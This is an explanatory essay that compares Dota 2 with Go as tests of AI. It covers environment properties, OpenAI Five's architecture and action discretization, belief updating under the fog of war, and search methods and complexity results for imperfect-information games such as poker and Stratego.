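# Dota and similar video games as a test of AI between Go and real-world tasks

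## How does Dota differ from Go?

Dota 2 is a team video game that the American company Valve released in 2013. Go is a board game invented in China more than 2,500 years ago. Researchers use games to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI), including backgammon in 1992, chess in 1997 and Atari console games in 2013. After AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, defeated a Go world champion in 2016, researchers looked for a harder game. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, chose Dota 2 because its researchers thought the game was closer than Go to the problems machines will meet outside games.

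### The rules of the two games

Two people play Go on a board of 19 by 19 lines, which cross at 361 points. One player has black stones and the other white, and they take turns placing a stone on an empty point, where it stays unless captured. A player captures a stone or connected group of stones, and removes it from the board, by occupying the last empty point next to it. The ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position, because otherwise the players could capture the same two stones back and forth forever. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who has surrounded more territory wins. Go involves no chance, and both players can see the whole board throughout the game.

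In Dota, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, which has its own abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, constantly march from each base towards the other and attack any enemy units or buildings on their way. Killing creeps earns gold, which players spend on items that strengthen their heroes, so a team has to weigh gathering resources now against attacking before the enemy grows stronger. All ten players act at the same time instead of taking turns, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and darkness, called the fog of war, covers the rest.

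Dota has far more rules than Go. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the rules of Go take about a page in first-order logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules. Dota's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, according to OpenAI (2018), and Valve changes them about once every two weeks. A computer needs milliseconds to work out one tick of Dota, the smallest step of game time, and nanoseconds to update a Go board, so each step of practice takes something like a million times more computation in Dota.

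### OpenAI's claim

In June 2018, OpenAI announced that its Dota system had begun to beat amateur teams and explained why it had chosen such a game. It wrote that, compared with chess and Go, complex video games "start to capture the messiness and continuous nature of the real world". It hoped that a system able to master them would be highly general, with applications outside games, and it promised to judge the project ultimately by its use in real-world tasks.

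*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) is the later, full technical account, which OpenAI first released in December 2019. It kept the sentence almost unchanged but replaced "messiness" with "complexity". The new word is easier to defend because one can measure complexity, at least crudely, by counting units, moves and lines of code. "Messiness" can also suggest an unsettled goal, whereas Dota's goal is clear. In both versions, the claim is only that the games start to capture what the real world is like.

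Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained the idea more loosely in an August 2018 interview, The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings in Dota 2*. He described chess and Go as "very cerebral, but not continuous". Their players can stop and think before a move, which gives a computer a big advantage, whereas Dota leaves no time to pause. "Continuous" has two meanings here. It covers smooth variation, as in a position on a map, and also a clock that keeps running. A game could have either property without the other.

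### Agents, rewards and OpenAI Five

Russell and Norvig (2010), in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The environment may be a room, a road or a piece of software. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do. Berner and colleagues define it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. In symbols, π(a | o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability of taking action a at step t, given everything the agent has observed so far.

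Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (Poole and Mackworth, 2017) describes an agent that starts with a set of possible states and a set of actions. At each moment, it observes the state of the environment, receives a reward (a number that is higher for better results), and has to work out what to do from these. Russell compares this to a baby learning to stand, for whom being upright is a positive reward and falling over is a negative one. Poole and Mackworth mainly cover the simplest case, in which the agent sees everything and acts alone, but a Dota player sees only part of the game and plays with and against others.

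In a game, an agent can play against a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, is nearly as old as AI research. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, shown on television in 1956, learned essentially from scratch by playing against itself. In 1992, Gerry Tesauro used 1.5 million games of self-play to bring a backgammon program to world-champion level. Russell considers Go and Dota 2 good testing grounds for such methods because the rules determine who wins and so provide the reward.

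OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for Dota, combined reinforcement learning and self-play. Its policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, and five copies of it each controlled one hero. In August 2018 the system lost two matches to professionals at The International, the game's world championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) called it the first AI to defeat world champions in an esport. *AI beats e-sports world champions for the first time* (Landi, 2019) reported the same score from the live event in San Francisco.

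### A textbook list of properties

Russell and Norvig sort environments by a small number of properties. An environment is fully observable if the agent's sensors pick up everything relevant to its choice of action, and otherwise partially observable. It is static if nothing can change while the agent deliberates, and otherwise dynamic. It is discrete if states, times and actions come in separate steps, and continuous if they vary smoothly over a range. It is episodic, in their usage, if each decision stands alone, and sequential if a decision now could affect later ones. It may contain one agent or several. Russell and Norvig also consider whether chance affects the outcome of actions and whether the agent knows the rules, but OpenAI did not base its comparison on these two distinctions.

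These labels matter because a method that works in one kind of environment can be useless in another. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned to beat the best existing programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, all within a day. But Russell writes that it works only for discrete, observable, two-player games with known rules, and would not work at all for driving or teaching. The hardest environments in Russell and Norvig's scheme are partially observable, multiagent, subject to chance, sequential, dynamic, continuous and unknown. Driving a taxi, their example of a hard real task, has all of these properties except the last, because the driver mostly knows how roads and cars behave.

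Russell and Norvig argue that the difficulty of an environment depends on how complicated the relation is between the agent's behaviour, its observations and the measure of its success, rather than on whether the environment is real or artificial. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the physical world, but the lighting never varies, only familiar parts arrive, and the robot can only accept or reject them. A program that picks news stories for a website runs entirely in software, but it has to interest readers and earn money from advertisers, which is a far richer problem. On that view, being artificial does not disqualify a video game as a step towards real tasks.

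For Go, Dota and one ordinary job, running a small shop, the list comes out like this:

| Property | Go | Dota 2 | Running a small shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable? | Fully: both players see the board | Partially: fog covers most of the map | Partially: customers' wishes and rivals' plans stay out of sight |
| Static? | Yes, apart from the players' clocks | No | No, though many decisions can wait a day |
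| Discrete? | Yes | Strictly yes, but in very fine steps | Mixed: the shopkeeper counts stock in units, while time and demand vary smoothly |
| Do earlier actions affect later decisions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate runs with a reset in between? | Yes, about 150 moves each | Yes, about 45 minutes each | No |
| Other agents? | One opponent | Four teammates and five opponents | Customers, staff, suppliers and competitors |

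The entries for the shop depend on how broadly the job is defined. Russell and Norvig make the same point about medical diagnosis. If the task is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, each case is independent, but if the doctor can order tests and watch how treatment goes, each step affects the next. Similarly, setting today's price for milk is a small and nearly self-contained problem, while keeping the shop in business for ten years is neither. If the job is defined broadly, Dota shares more of the shop's properties than Go does, which supports OpenAI's comparison in outline. It does not establish how similar Dota is to running a shop, because a single label such as "partially observable" covers anything from an enemy behind a hill to a change in what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

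Weld and Fox had already drawn this contrast in 2008, in slides for a University of Washington course that compared chess with robot football. They described both as sequential, but chess as more or less static, deterministic, observable and discrete, and robot football as the opposite in each of those respects. *Environment types*, a teaching slide from the National University of Singapore, describes the real world as partially observable, subject to chance, sequential, dynamic, continuous and multi-agent. Dota let researchers study most of these properties together without building a robot.

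### Which of the differences hold up

The hidden map does separate Dota from Go. A Go player can see all the relevant information on the board, with one small exception, because the ko rule makes some moves illegal depending on what happened on the previous turn. OpenAI's 2018 estimate of about 400 values for a Go position included 361 for the points and a few more for ko. A Dota team can't see where hidden enemies are, so its players have to infer this from what they saw earlier and what they know of the opponent's habits.

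How much of a game an agent can observe depends on its sensors as well as on the game. OpenAI Five read numbers from the game program instead of looking at a screen. It received all its information at once at every step, whereas a human has to click on parts of the map to inspect them. The fog makes Dota partially observable for every player, but OpenAI Five's data also left out some things that humans could see. For a time these included shrapnel zones, areas where projectiles rain down on enemies. OpenAI reported that the system learned to walk out of a zone, since it could register its falling health, but not to avoid walking in.

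An equally clear difference is that Dota continues while a player decides. In tournament Go, the position doesn't change while a player thinks, though the player's remaining time runs down. Russell and Norvig classify chess with a clock as "semidynamic" for this reason, and Go with a clock belongs in the same class. In Dota, which is dynamic, the enemy can move at any time, so an agent that has not yet decided has in effect decided to do nothing. A professional game of Go can last from one hour to six or more. In a 150-move game, one to six hours allows between 24 seconds and nearly two and a half minutes per move. OpenAI Five chose an action every 0.133 seconds.

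Continuity is a less clear difference from Go, because Dota runs on a digital computer and nothing in it is strictly continuous. Time advances in steps of a thirtieth of a second, and the program stores every position with a finite number of digits. OpenAI made the game even coarser for its system, which acted only on every fourth frame and chose from a finite list of actions. When it aimed at a place on the ground, it picked coordinates on a grid around the hero.

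Russell and Norvig remark that the input from a digital camera is also discrete, but people usually treat it as continuous because it represents smoothly varying light and positions. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls Dota's time and space "quasi-continuous", but earlier in the same chapter he describes the world of StarCraft as discrete, with only a few types of objects. Like Dota, StarCraft is a real-time strategy game that runs in ticks and has units that move freely about a map. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless "continuous" is a matter of degree.

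A Go agent can treat each of the board's 361 points as a separate case. Two neighbouring points may have entirely different consequences, with a move on one saving a group of stones and a move on the other losing it. A Dota hero can stand in too many places for an agent to usefully treat each one separately, but a small step usually changes little, so what the agent learns in one spot should mostly apply in the next. This is perhaps a better basis for comparison than how the computer represents positions, and it puts Dota far from Go and fairly close to driving.

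Go and Dota are both multi-agent environments, with two agents in Go and ten in Dota. Under Russell and Norvig's test, the other party counts as an agent if it is best described as pursuing a measure of success that depends on what the first agent does. A Go opponent clearly passes. Dota's creeps move and fight, but they fail the test because they follow a fixed routine, and are better understood as part of the environment. The relations among the agents matter more than their number. Go is purely competitive, since whatever one player gains the other loses. Dota is competitive between the teams and cooperative within them, so a player has to work out what four allies are about to do as well as what five enemies want.

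The remaining item on the list, "non-episodic", causes the most confusion because "episode" has two meanings. For Russell and Norvig, an episode consists of one observation and one action, and the next episode does not depend on earlier actions. Their example is again an assembly-line inspector, whose decision about one part does not affect the next. In Go, a stone placed early can decide a fight a hundred moves later, and earlier actions also affect later ones in Dota. Both games are therefore sequential in the textbook sense, so this property does not distinguish them.

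In reinforcement learning, an "episode" is one complete run of a task, from a start to a definite end, after which the environment resets. Berner and colleagues use the word this way when they say that a Dota episode lasts about 20,000 steps. Both games are episodic in this sense. A Dota game ends when the loser's ancient is destroyed, a Go game ends when both players pass, and nothing carries over to the next game. Russell and Norvig come close to this usage when they call each game of a chess tournament an episode, even though play within the game is sequential. Neither meaning supports the claim that Go is episodic and Dota is not.

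Dota differs from Go in length. In *Human Compatible*, Russell replaces "episodic" on his list with the length of time over which the agent's decisions count. This can be very short, as in emergency braking, intermediate, as in a chess game of up to about a hundred moves, or very long, as in a taxi ride to the airport, which takes hundreds of thousands of decisions at a hundred per second. A match of Dota falls between the chess game and the taxi ride. The change makes the list more useful for comparing games, since two sequential tasks can differ by a factor of a thousand in how long a mistake takes to show.

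### How large are the two games?

Berner and colleagues compare Dota and Go by number of decisions, observed values and available actions. A 45-minute Dota match at 30 frames per second contains 81,000 frames, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth, making about 20,000 decisions. A game of Go has about 150 moves. At each decision, OpenAI Five received around 16,000 values and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero, compared with about 6,000 values and about 250 legal moves in Go. Dota is larger by a factor of about 130 in decisions, less than 3 in observed values, and 32 to 320 in available actions.

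How much larger Dota is than Go depends on the method of counting. The figure of 20,000 for a game's length, for example, follows from OpenAI's decision to have its system act on every fourth frame. Acting on every eighth frame would have made it 10,000 for the same game. The 2018 version of the system issued only 150 to 170 actions per minute out of a possible 450, or around 7,000 in a match. OpenAI explained that most actions in Dota, such as ordering a hero to walk somewhere, have little effect individually, whereas almost every move in Go is strategic. The number of decisions is therefore a poor measure of how many *important* decisions a game involves, and nobody has offered a number for those. It is still a fair measure of how hard it is to trace a win or a loss back to the choices that caused it.

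The comparison of observed values depends heavily on how they are counted. OpenAI's 2018 post represented a Go board with about 400 values and Dota with 20,000, a ratio of 50 to 1. In the paper, Go has 6,000 values and the ratio is less than 3 to 1. The post counts each point on the Go board once, while the paper counts sixteen or seventeen yes-or-no values for each point. Most of Dota's values are decimal numbers or categories with hundreds of possibilities, so each can carry far more information than one of Go's. The ratio of 3 to 1 therefore almost certainly understates the difference. The two sources also give different lengths for a chess game, 40 moves in the post and 80 in the paper, presumably because one counts a move by each side together and the other counts them separately.

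The number of possible actions depends even more on how one counts. OpenAI's first system had a list of 170,000 possible actions per hero, of which about 1,000 were valid on an average tick, not counting continuous choices such as exactly where to aim. By that narrow count, a Dota player has only four times as many options as a Go player. If one counts for the whole team instead, five heroes with 8,000 to 80,000 actions each have between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁵ combinations at every step. Russell gives at least 10⁵⁰ possible moves for a StarCraft player, who commands a whole army, against about 100 for Go. Numbers this large rule out any method that examines the options one at a time. They are a worse guide to how hard it is to play well, because a great many of the combinations have almost the same effect.

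All the figures for Dota describe the version that OpenAI Five played, which was smaller than the one people play. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but the system supported only 17. There are about 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes and about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ from 117, which is more than four billion times as many, and each matchup calls for somewhat different play. OpenAI also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the technical complexity of supporting them.

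## What changes when part of the map is hidden?

A Go program can ignore how the game reached its current position because, apart from ko, the board shows everything that matters. A Dota player can't, because fog hides part of the map. Suppose a team sees no enemies near one of its towers. If all five enemies were fighting on the far side of the map three seconds ago, the tower is safe for the moment. If nobody has seen them for half a minute, they may be standing in the fog beside it. The view is the same in both cases, so an agent that reacts only to its current view has to treat them alike. To tell them apart, an agent needs to remember when and where the enemies were last seen and work out what they have probably done since.

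### Beliefs

An agent can't learn a separate response to every possible history of a match as long as Dota's. It needs a summary of the history. The standard one is a belief, which gives a probability for each hidden state that the world could be in. The agent revises its belief with Bayes' rule whenever it observes something. It multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of making that observation in that state, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one. In symbols, if b(s) is the old probability of state s and o is the observation, the new probability is

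b′(s) = P(o | s) b(s) / Σ P(o | s′) b(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible states s′.

Suppose an enemy hero has disappeared. From the hero's past behaviour, the agent estimates a probability of 0.5 that the hero is in the forest, 0.3 that it is heading for the top of the map, and 0.2 that it is heading for the bottom. A lookout near the top then sees nothing. It would spot a hero heading that way 80% of the time, but it cannot see the other two places.

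| Where the hero is | Old probability | Chance that the lookout sees nothing | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the forest | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Heading top | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Heading bottom | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The products add up to 0.76, and dividing each by 0.76 gives the last column. Seeing nothing raised the estimated danger at the bottom of the map, although nobody looked there. The agent also has to allow for movement between observations. If a hero in the forest has a one in ten chance of setting off for the bottom in the next second, a tenth of the forest's probability moves to the bottom, and the belief becomes roughly 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33.

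In this example, the lookout's 80% depends on the map, which stays the same, but the opponent can change the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An opponent who knows that the agent expects an ambush in the forest can go to the bottom instead, and an agent that foresees this should revise its belief again. In a game, a belief about where the enemy is therefore includes assumptions about how the enemy chooses where to go.

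### Why Go-style search fails

AlphaZero chooses a move in Go by searching through possible moves and replies, using a neural network to estimate the value of the resulting positions. This works because a Go position has a single value under best play, no matter how the players got there or what else they might have done.

The children's game of matching pennies shows how hidden moves undermine this. The first player puts down a coin, heads or tails, and covers it. The second player then puts down another, winning a point from the first if the coins match and losing one if they differ. The players move in turn, as in Go, but the second player can't see the first move.

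The value of having put down heads depends on how often the first player chooses heads. If the first player chooses heads half the time, the second player can only guess, and both average zero. If the first player chooses heads nine times out of ten, the second player can answer heads every time and win 0.8 points per game on average. In general, a first player who chooses heads with probability p averages −|2p − 1| against the best reply, which reaches its maximum of zero at p = ½.

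A Go-style search by the first player would assign one number to each position. Under best play, heads and tails are both worth zero. These values don't show that the program should randomise, so it could choose heads every time, and an opponent who notices will win every game.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which choosing each move equally often would be wrong. It changes rock-paper-scissors so that any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40%, and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every choice averages zero, so a search that looks one move ahead can't find these percentages.

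Strategies like these form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that in two-player, turn-taking games with nothing hidden, a player can always choose the best move without randomising. When information is hidden, a player may need to randomise. A Dota team that always ambushes from the same patch of forest is as predictable as the player who always chooses heads.

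### Searching over beliefs

Brown and colleagues repaired the search by redefining what counts as a position. In their example, two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, the players can't see even their own cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, and a referee who can see the cards picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card. The two versions are strategically the same, but the second has no private information. Its position, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state, consists of the public events so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold.

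A public belief state has a single value under best play, as a Go position does, so a program can search over such states. The program ReBeL looks a few moves ahead from the current state and uses a neural network to estimate the values of the belief states at the end of that search. It repeatedly adjusts both players' strategies until they are close to an equilibrium for this small part of the game. The result becomes a training example for the network, and ReBeL repeats the process from one of the later belief states. When nothing is hidden, the method is close to AlphaZero. Brown and colleagues proved that it converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player Texas hold'em poker.

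The method's weakness is that the belief can get very large. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, and a network can take a probability for each as input. In Dota, each of the five enemy heroes could be anywhere in the fog, with unknown health, gold and items. A program can't list all these possibilities, so it would need to compress or sample the belief. ReBeL's guarantee also covers only two players, although a team whose members share all their information comes close to being one player.

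### What the complexity results cover

Complexity theory offers a more general way to ask how much harder a game becomes when part of the map is hidden. It classifies problems by how fast the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. For problems in the class P, the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. For those in PSPACE, the memory grows no faster than that, but the time may grow exponentially. EXPTIME contains problems a computer can solve in exponential time. NEXP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time, though finding one may take far longer. Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem there.

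| Problem | What the input contains | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for one agent that sees everything | Tables listing every state and transition | P-complete |
| Planning for one agent that sees part of the state | The same, with a table of observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Planning for a team whose members each have their own view | The same, with observations for each member | NEXP-complete |
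| Go on a board of any size, with the basic ko rule | The stones on the board | EXPTIME-complete |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the first two results in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). The third comes from Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013). All three concern whether some policy can collect at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps, which must be smaller than the number of states. They can be compared directly because only the agents' view changes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes partial observability as raising the problem's complexity by one class and separate views as raising it by one more. It adds that teammates avoid the second increase if they make all their observations public.

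The gap between the first two rows depends on P and PSPACE being different, which almost all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no fast general method for the team problem can exist.

Although EXPTIME includes PSPACE, J. M. Robson's 1983 result for Go does not show that Go is harder than planning with hidden information, because the results measure the input differently. A Go position on an n by n board takes only n² entries to write down, while the planning results assume a list of every state as input. For ordinary Go, that list would have about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Given the list, a computer could solve Go in time polynomial in its length. Robson's result also depends on the rules, and the exact class of Go is still unknown under the superko rule, which forbids repeating any earlier position.

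Dota has too many states to list in a table, so its natural description is the game's code, which is tiny by comparison. Mundhenk and colleagues showed in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) that for very succinct descriptions, no algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. A large share of the theoretical difficulty can therefore come from how compactly the problem is described, whether or not part of the map is hidden.

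Some versions of planning with hidden information are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani and colleagues proved this in 1999 for a single agent with no fixed time limit. In *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication*, Coulombe and Lynch (2022) studied a game in which two teammates and an opponent take turns sending bits to a simple machine, and each teammate sees only some of the opponent's moves. Even though the machine has a limited number of states, the game is undecidable if each teammate can tell the other less than one bit per round on average. It becomes decidable if they can share everything about their moves.

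We can conclude little from these results about how hard it is to play one particular game well. They apply to families of problems that grow without limit, whereas Go on a 19 by 19 board and a given version of Dota are single cases. They also concern the hardest problems in each family. In the proof by Bernstein and colleagues, two agents each see a different square of a huge grid and have to name tiles that would fit together in a consistent pattern, which has little in common with Dota. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found restricted kinds of team problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P. Finally, the results concern optimal play, but a program can beat every human without playing close to optimally, as AlphaZero did in Go despite Robson's theorem.

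### How OpenAI Five coped

OpenAI Five relied on a memory inside its neural network, an LSTM (long short-term memory) with 4,096 units. It did not calculate explicit beliefs or search. At every step, the network updates the numbers held in these units using their previous values and the latest observation, then uses the result to choose an action. Berner and colleagues report that the LSTM accounted for 84% of the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

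Nobody programmed the network to keep track of missing enemies. Training rewarded good results, so it could favour remembering where a hero had vanished if this led to better decisions. The network's 4,096 units could in principle hold something equivalent to a belief about where the enemies were. But the network output only actions and an estimate of future reward, not probabilities for enemy positions.

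The training method limited what the network could learn to remember. OpenAI split its matches into stretches of 16 decisions, or about two seconds, and traced errors back only within each stretch. The network's memory carried over between stretches, so it could still use older information, but training did not directly correct it for having forgotten something ten seconds earlier.

The system drew each action at random from the policy's probabilities, so it could mix its actions without calculating an equilibrium. Self-play gave it some reason to do so, since a copy of itself could learn to exploit predictable habits. Search would have been difficult to add. Methods that work in poker, where there are relatively few hidden possibilities to track, did not scale to games with far more hidden information, and Dota's slow game engine would have made search take a lot of computing time.

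The rules of Dota also helped, because teammates share their vision. The five copies of the network therefore received the same observations, except for a few values such as each unit's distance from the copy's own hero. No copy had to infer what another had seen, which removed much of the extra difficulty in the team version of the planning problem, although the copies still chose their actions separately.

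OpenAI Five's victories do not show how well it inferred what was in the fog. Its human opponents couldn't see through the fog either, and a team that fights more accurately can win even if it guesses worse about where its enemies are.

### Poker and Stratego

Poker and Stratego hide information, but like Go, they have turns and discrete moves, so they isolate the effect of hidden information better than Dota does.

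Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019. It computed a base strategy through self-play in eight days, at an estimated cost of $144 at market rates, far less than AlphaZero's training. During play it improved on this strategy by searching. Brown and colleagues explain that, where the search stopped, Pluribus let each player choose among several ready-made strategies for the rest of the hand instead of assigning the position a single value. Its own plan therefore had to work against opponents who adapt. The method has no strong theoretical guarantee with more than two players.

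Poker's hidden part is small, however. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A player can see where the enemy pieces stand but learns a piece's type only when it fights. Each player has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in poker. Perolat and colleagues considered search impractical for this reason, and their program DeepNash used neither search nor explicit beliefs. Its network received the last 40 moves and a record of which types each piece could still be.

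DeepNash changed how self-play learns. In games with hidden moves, ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies without settling. In matching pennies, for example, if one player favours heads, the opponent learns to exploit this, so the first player shifts towards tails, and the cycle continues. DeepNash's algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a reference policy, which makes learning settle on a policy. That policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games, this sequence of policies provably approaches an equilibrium. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and reached third place in its rankings.

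Three years later, another program surpassed the best humans at Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which did not adapt to him.

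Ataraxos combines self-play with a search over what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. After training the policy, Sokota and colleagues trained a second network to predict the types of those pieces. They could check its predictions because the simulator contains the true types. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network instead of listing all 10³³. It plays out its candidate moves on each sampled arrangement and averages the results. It then raises the probabilities of the better moves and picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

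Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that its reinforcement learning cost about one five-hundredth as much in computing as DeepNash's and took one thirtieth as many games. They improved both the self-play training and the search, so we can't tell from the result against Niemeijer how much the explicit beliefs contributed. Still, the result shows that a game with an enormous number of hidden possibilities can be inexpensive for a machine to master.

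### How much difficulty hiding adds by itself

Fog of War chess comes close to a controlled experiment on the effect of hiding information. It uses the same board and pieces as ordinary chess, but players see only the squares their pieces could move to, and they win by capturing the king. In ordinary chess, a king and rook can always beat a lone king. Stannat (2026) proved in *Fog of War Chess* that from some starting positions they can no longer guarantee a win, even if the player knows where the enemy king starts. A king with two rooks or a queen still can.

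In the full game, a player must track far more possibilities. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that about a million positions are often consistent with what a player has seen, and sometimes a billion. Reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks can involve 10¹⁸ positions. The paper's program, Obscuro, keeps the list of possible positions in memory, searches from a random sample of at most a few hundred, and ignores positions that both players know they have both ruled out. In August 2024 it beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4.

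Obscuro had to randomise, but it chose among at most three moves, and only when it evaluated randomising as safe. It scored 70% against a version of itself that randomised more freely.

A computer had beaten the world champion at ordinary chess 27 years earlier. Some of this delay must reflect how few people worked on the fog version, rather than its difficulty. Obscuro ran on consumer hardware and used Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, to evaluate positions. The main obstacle had been the lack of a suitable search method.

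Generals.io is closer to Dota. Two players with growing armies try to capture each other's base on a grid, both moving at the same time every half second. Each sees only their own cells and the neighbouring ones. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for this game in seven days on four graphics processors. It used no search and no explicit beliefs about what was hidden. Its input included simple memory aids, such as the location of the enemy base once the agent had seen it, and the last 512 turns of the opponent's army and land totals, which the game makes public. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Generals.io has a much smaller map than Dota and an extremely fast simulator, but a fairly simple method worked even though part of the map was hidden.

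On this evidence, hiding information mainly changes which methods work, and adds much less to the computing cost than the complexity classes might suggest. The search that made AlphaZero so strong stops working, and researchers needed years to develop replacements. With the right methods, machines reached superhuman play in poker and Stratego for between $144 and a few thousand dollars. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, and the fog by itself probably explains only a small part of that. The fog's effect may still be larger in Dota than in poker or Stratego, because it makes the game's other difficulties worse. A longer match gives an agent more to remember, and a hero moving freely across a finely divided map has far more places to hide than a piece on a board.

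## What changes when movement is continuous and the clock does not stop?

A human player can click anywhere on the screen at any moment. OpenAI Five's network could only choose from lists with a fixed number of options, so OpenAI had to turn continuous movement and a running clock into a series of such choices.

### Turning movement into a list

Berner and colleagues built each action from up to four parts. The network chose a type of action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, from at most 30 types. If the action needed a target, the network chose one of 189 units. To aim at the ground, it chose a horizontal and a vertical offset, each a whole number from −4 to 4, which gives a grid of 81 places around the hero or the chosen unit. It also chose a delay of zero to three frames before the action.

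Together these make 30 × 189 × 81 × 4 = 1,837,080 combinations. The network scored each part separately, which would take only 30 + 189 + 81 + 4 = 304 scores with one output per part. The real total was considerably higher, though still in the hundreds, because the network had two outputs for choosing a unit and three for choosing an offset. One of the unit outputs was used only for teleporting across the map. Players teleport much less often than they cast other spells, so with a shared output, what the network learned from those spells would have overridden what it learned about teleporting.

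Most of the combinations are meaningless, such as an attack with an offset. Simple filters also removed unavailable actions, such as a spell that was still recharging. In the matches against OG, an average of 8.1 action types were available at a time. A move uses only the offset and the delay, so there are 81 × 4 = 324 ways to move. An attack uses only the unit and the delay, so there are 756 ways to attack. The hero Sniper's shrapnel ability uses all three, which allows 61,236 combinations. This helps explain why the average number of options ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the hero.

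The grid makes movement and aiming less precise. The 80 places around a hero lie in only 48 different directions, so a hero can't always head straight for its destination. This matters little for walking, because the network can correct the hero's course at the next decision, but it can't correct a spell aimed at the ground once the spell is cast. OpenAI Five had trouble with the geometry of one such spell, Fissure, which the hero Earthshaker uses to raise a long barrier, and it rated this hero lower than human players usually do. The coarse grid may have contributed, although judging where a barrier will trap an enemy is hard even with precise aim.

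### Dividing up time

OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, which adds up to about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute match. Skipping frames saved computation and left fewer decisions between an action and its reward, but it made timing less precise. To restore that precision, OpenAI let the network choose which of the four frames to act on. The network never learned to use this option, and always acting on the first frame worked better. OpenAI Five beat the world champions even though its timing could be off by up to a tenth of a second.

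The clock was also less strict in training than in a match. The game engine paused if the network had not chosen an action in time. OpenAI also ran its training games at about half speed, so a 45-minute match took about an hour and a half. It did this because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once, which produced more practice in total. This is impossible in real settings such as a motorway, where an engineer can't slow everything down to give a learning car more time to choose.

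### The cost of simulating ahead

Hidden information is one reason Go-style search doesn't work in Dota, but search would be slow even if the whole map were visible, because Dota's engine needs milliseconds to compute each tick. If a tick takes one millisecond, simulating the next ten seconds of a fight, or 300 ticks, takes 0.3 seconds, more than twice the time between OpenAI Five's decisions. Comparing a hundred ways the fight could go would take 30 seconds on one processor, by which time the fight would be over.

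Searches in Go and Dota would differ in speed by less than the millionfold gap between the two game engines, because a program like AlphaZero spends most of its time running its neural network and very little moving stones. But a search in Dota would also need a neural network, and would have to predict the actions of ten heroes.

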